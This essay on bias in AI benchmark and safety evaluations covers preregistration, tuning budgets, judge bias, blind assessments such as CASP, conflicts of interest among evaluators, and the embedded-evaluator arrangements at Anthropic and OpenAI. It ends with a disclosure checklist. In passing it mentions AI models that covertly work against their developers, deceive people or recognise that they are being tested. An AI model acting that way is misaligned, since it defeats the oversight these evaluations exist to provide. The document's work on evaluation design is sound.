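Someone independent also has to confirm the date of a study's plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026 and published the plan's hash, a string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a character. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan matches the one the researchers had when they published the hash. But the paper acknowledges that only a private repository records the time, and with such a record less scrupulous researchers could write a plan after seeing the results and backdate it. Depositing the plan in a public registry would solve this.

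Horton and colleagues doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer stops researchers from trying versions until one works. That is true, but researchers can also run a cheap experiment privately a hundred times and then register the version that won. Registration is most convincing when the test data do not exist yet or someone else holds them.

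Software can enforce part of a plan. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, the analysis stops if a script differs from its registered version, though the researchers later amended the list of scripts. The compression study reports a failed attempt to have its tools check compliance automatically during the work, and reports that the check is not active in any of the project's settings files.

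### Fair settings and fair grades

Birch's makers know best how to run it, so Alder's engineer could send them the rules and some practice documents, then test whatever configuration they return. If they refuse, she has no better configuration than before, but she can report that she asked.

She can then fall back on equal tuning budgets. Boulesteix warns against comparing a new method with obsolete versions of its competitors, or with good methods that have poor settings. A budget can be set as a number of configurations, hours of work or money spent on computing, but none of these measures includes the three months the engineer spent on Alder before the comparison began.

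Equal budgets do not fully cancel luck either. Suppose each system gets 50 configurations on the 200-question test from the earlier tuning example. Birch's configurations behave alike, so their scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the best score will be about 2.3 points too high. Alder's settings change its behaviour more. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5, its best score will be about 5.2 points too high, giving it an advantage of nearly 3 points over Birch. Scoring each system's chosen configuration once on fresh questions removes this advantage.

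Blinding is easy to attempt and easy to check. OpenAI hid the models' names from GDPval's graders, but the graders may have recognized some models by their style. An author can ask the graders afterwards to guess which of two systems wrote each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Putting all the answers into one format helps, although it may remove something customers care about.

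When there are only two model judges, one from each company, ignoring each judge's score for its own company's system can make the comparison less fair. In the invented example below, both answers deserve 80 points. Each judge adds 4 points to its own company's answer, and the judge from the company that makes Birch also takes 5 points off every answer.

| | Alder's answer | Birch's answer |
|---|---|---|
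| Judge from Alder's makers | 84 | 80 |
| Judge from Birch's makers | 75 | 79 |
| Average of both judges | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Each company's own judge ignored | 75 | 80 |

The plain average correctly shows a tie because the two biases cancel. Dropping the home verdicts leaves Alder with only the harsh judge's score, so it loses by 5 points. The author can fix this by subtracting each judge's average score before dropping its home verdict, or by using only judges from companies with no system in the comparison.

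### What to publish

Peters and colleagues advise benchmark authors to leave their own systems out. This prevents a misleading win but can also hide a loss, so authors should decide whether to include their system before testing and record the decision in the registered plan. Marking the authors' system in the results table takes no real effort and, though it doesn't remove any bias, lets readers know which score to check first.

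A benchmark's author should disclose who paid for the tasks, who has seen the answers and who employs the graders. The author should secure the right to disclose this before signing a contract, which Epoch AI failed to do for FrontierMath.

Releasing every system's answers lets other people apply a different metric, rubric or judge. Many authors publish too little for even a simple check. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, 13 of the 57 papers that use SMOTE as a baseline give only plots, averages or ranks, so readers can't compare the two methods on any single data set. In the 43 papers that do compare them data set by data set, about a fifth of the listed data sets (201 of 1,034) are missing from the comparison. Three papers account for 123 of the missing data sets, so the omissions may be less suspicious than the total suggests.

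Publishing every answer conflicts with keeping some items private, because answers usually reveal the questions. An author can publish the answers to some items and give the rest to an outsider to regrade.

The SMOTE auditors also scored 71 studies on seven good practices that are easy to follow and that a reviewer can verify from the paper. The median study followed three, and only one study followed all seven. Significance testing did become more common, and the share of studies without any test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. The auditors credit a widely read guide, software that ran the tests, and reviewers who came to expect them. By contrast, fewer than one study in ten uses the metric PR-AUC, even though a paper recommending it has more than 5,000 citations. Public registries already exist, but few machine learning reviewers ask for registration, and further advice to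 authors probably won't change much until they do.

### Blind assessments in biology

In computational biology, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) combines several of these safeguards. The organisers use proteins whose three-dimensional shapes experimenters have recently determined but can keep secret for a while. Research teams receive each protein's amino acid sequence and predict its shape. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results, using agreed criteria.

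Each team runs its own system, so a losing team can't blame the organisers for choosing bad settings. The answers are secret, so teams can't tune their systems to them. The DREAM Challenges (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) apply this format to problems in genomics and medicine, and typically limit how often a team may submit.

Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, call this model the gold standard for rigorous benchmarking. One of them, Gustavo Stolovitzky, founded DREAM and co-wrote *The self-assessment trap*, so they aren't entirely neutral. But CASP has a strong record. It showed that a method called Rosetta was far ahead of its competitors, and years later that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had overtaken methods of Rosetta's kind. People would have had more reason to doubt AlphaFold2's margin if DeepMind had chosen the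 test proteins.

Blind evaluation works only if the systems have had no access to the answers, and AI makes that harder to guarantee. The vast biological databases used to train a model may contain a close relative of the secret protein. Before a US research programme pushed for novelty, more than 70% of newly determined structures were at least 95% similar in sequence to ones already known. Developers of large models often treat their training data as a trade secret, so organisers can't check for overlap. If outsiders can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the organisers also have to send their secret questions to one of the competitors.

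Schwartz and colleagues also worry about a leaderboard effect, in which teams submit many versions and keep whatever scores best. They compare it to early genetic studies that tested so many variants that some appeared linked to a disease by chance. The experimental answer can also be imperfect, because a protein may have a different shape in a crystal than in solution. A standard measure of distance can be useless for comparing two structures that differ only in the position of one hinge.

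One proposal is for organisers to keep a public leaderboard for practice and a separate hidden test set that is used only occasionally and refreshed regularly. Another is to publish rounded scores. On a test of 200 questions, one extra correct answer is worth half a percentage point. Rounding to the nearest 5 points would hide most of the small, lucky gains that a developer might otherwise accumulate, but it could also hide a real lead of 2 points.

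Separate tracks for open-weight models, closed models and entrants with limited computing power would help show whether a win came from a better method or from more resources. For closed models, Schwartz and colleagues suggest certificates describing the training data, along with evaluation logs and audits for leaked answers. The certificates are the weakest of these safeguards because, without an audit, readers have to trust the developer's description.

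Another suggestion is to choose the next experiments partly by selecting the cases where the models' predictions are least confident. This would concentrate expensive laboratory work on hard problems. But if the organisers use only some of the entered models to select cases, the test may be unfairly hard for those models, as with benchmarks filtered against one model.

These safeguards need a steady supply of new data, several years of funding and a neutral body to run them. They are easier to apply to forecasting benchmarks, because nobody knows the answers until the events happen. Organisers of an office-work benchmark have no experimentally determined answers to keep secret, but they can still commission new tasks, let each company configure its own model and stay out of the competition themselves.

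### Evaluators have interests too

Comparisons run by outside organisations can also be biased. Omer and several of Chatbot Arena's critics, for example, work for companies with a stake in the results. Evaluators that depend on AI companies for money or access have a reason not to offend them, and those that depend on public concern about AI have a reason to find something alarming.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. He also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can revoke its authority.

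METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report in public, which weakens the first objection. A captured evaluator would not be expected to do that, though the criticism cannot show what METR might have written without those ties. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer.

Commercial evaluators have more direct conflicts. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, Accenture would receive about $200 million a year, well under 1% of its revenue, but that could still matter a great deal to Faculty. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it gains when customers trust the models.

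Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, but a large contract from the company could make an evaluator financially dependent on it.

### What changes for safety evaluations

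A developer can't publish the questions from a biological-weapons test, or release the model's best answers for regrading, because they might help someone make a weapon. Trusted outsiders have to do the regrading instead.

Equal tuning budgets are also irrelevant when the developer needs to know the most its model can do. A registered plan should set the score that will trigger extra safeguards and a minimum effort, such as a version trained not to refuse, a week of tuning and 50 attempts at each task. The model's rank hardly matters, because it could be safer than all its rivals and still be too dangerous to release.

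Access matters much more for a safety evaluation than for an ordinary benchmark. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Outsiders who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

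Developers have tried two ways of bringing in outsiders, and Illinois will soon require a third. The three approaches differ in who picks the tests, who pays and who can block publication.

### Giving the tool away

With the third version of Petri, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic wanted Petri to remain independent of any AI company so that the industry would see its results as neutral. The new version makes it easier to change the auditor and the tested model separately. An add-on called Dish can run a test with a model's real instructions and scaffold, which should make it harder for the model to recognise the test.

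Meridian now controls changes to Petri, but whoever runs it still picks the scenarios, judges and settings, which leaves plenty of room for bias. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic wrote that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", according to VentureBeat. A developer can also practise on a public tool before publishing results, regardless of who maintains it.

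Whoever runs a test normally pays for the computing. Anthropic's announcement does not say who funds Meridian, which readers would need to know to judge its independence. The UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders can run the tool and report what they find, but a developer that runs it on an unreleased model decides what to publish.

The transfer therefore removes one company's control over the tool. It has little effect on how scenarios are chosen for a particular evaluation, and most of the remaining author advantage would come from that choice.

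### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began with six people from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

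Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier review of the risk report, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

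OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
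| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the embedded staff, provides the computing and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refuses.

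Apollo has similar limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against misunderstandings but gives OpenAI some control over evidence that Apollo can get only by talking to people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

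Critics object that OpenAI promised more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had pledged, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

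Delaying publication is a subtler restriction than redaction. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use. If assessors find that a model deceives people, it is reasonable only if the company also delays the model's release, because otherwise the public would get the model before the warning.

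Readers also need to know whether a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Evaluators could include such a statement in every redacted safety report.

The table puts the two kinds of voluntary arrangement side by side.

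| | Petri at Meridian Labs | METR inside Anthropic | Four assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tests | Whoever runs Petri | METR makes its own assessments | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Who pays | Whoever runs the test | Anthropic supplies equipment and offices, and opposes financial dependence | OpenAI supplies computing, and Transluce takes no fee |
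| Who can block publication | Nobody, for outsiders' tests of public models | Nobody, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and bars Transluce's results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's publication terms are the stronger of the two. It is still unclear how much either company's evaluators can find, because Transluce's six weeks will not end before mid-January 2027.

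Access also achieves little if the company can ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from specific safety claims by the developer and try to prove them false. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. A developer that commits to such a claim in advance finds it harder to reinterpret a bad result.

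### Audits required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI could end these voluntary arrangements, but Illinois will make some outside checks mandatory. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A requirement to undergo an audit alone leaves open who chooses the tests, who pays and what is published. If these audits work like financial audits, the developer will hire and pay the auditor, and the auditor will choose the tests. The auditor will then have a reason to keep its client happy, much as Faculty does with Anthropic. What is published will depend on what the law requires the company to disclose, rather than on its goodwill.

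An audit may also check less than an embedded evaluator would. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, even if those tests were too easy, while METR and Apollo are looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. A yearly audit can't replace that work when models change every few months, but it makes it harder for a company to stop answering questions altogether.

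### A checklist for developers

A developer that publishes a safety evaluation including its own model should do the following.

1. State the claim that the evaluation supports, and the result that would have disproved it. Give the date on which you fixed both, and deposit the plan with somebody outside the company.
2. Name the exact version of each model. Say whether your own is the one you released, and whether you also tested a version trained not to refuse.
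3. For dangerous capabilities, report the tools, attempts and hours of tuning, and give the highest score that anybody obtained, inside or outside the company.
4. Say who wrote the scenarios and which models they used to develop them. Identify any scenarios based on failures of your own earlier models.
5. Say whether you trained on the scenarios or on similar material, or used the results to choose between versions of the model.
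6. Let competitors check the settings for their models before you publish. Print their objections if you disagree.
7. Give each judge's scores separately, with its company's name, and have people check a sample of the grades without knowing which model they are reading.
8. Report how often each model said that it suspected a test.
9. List the runs, scenarios and models that you left out, with reasons.
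10. Name the outsiders who examined the work, who paid them, what access you refused and how long you delayed their report. Let them state in their own words whether your redactions affect the conclusion.
11. Release the transcripts that are safe to publish, and give the rest to an evaluator who can regrade them and publish the new scores without your approval.
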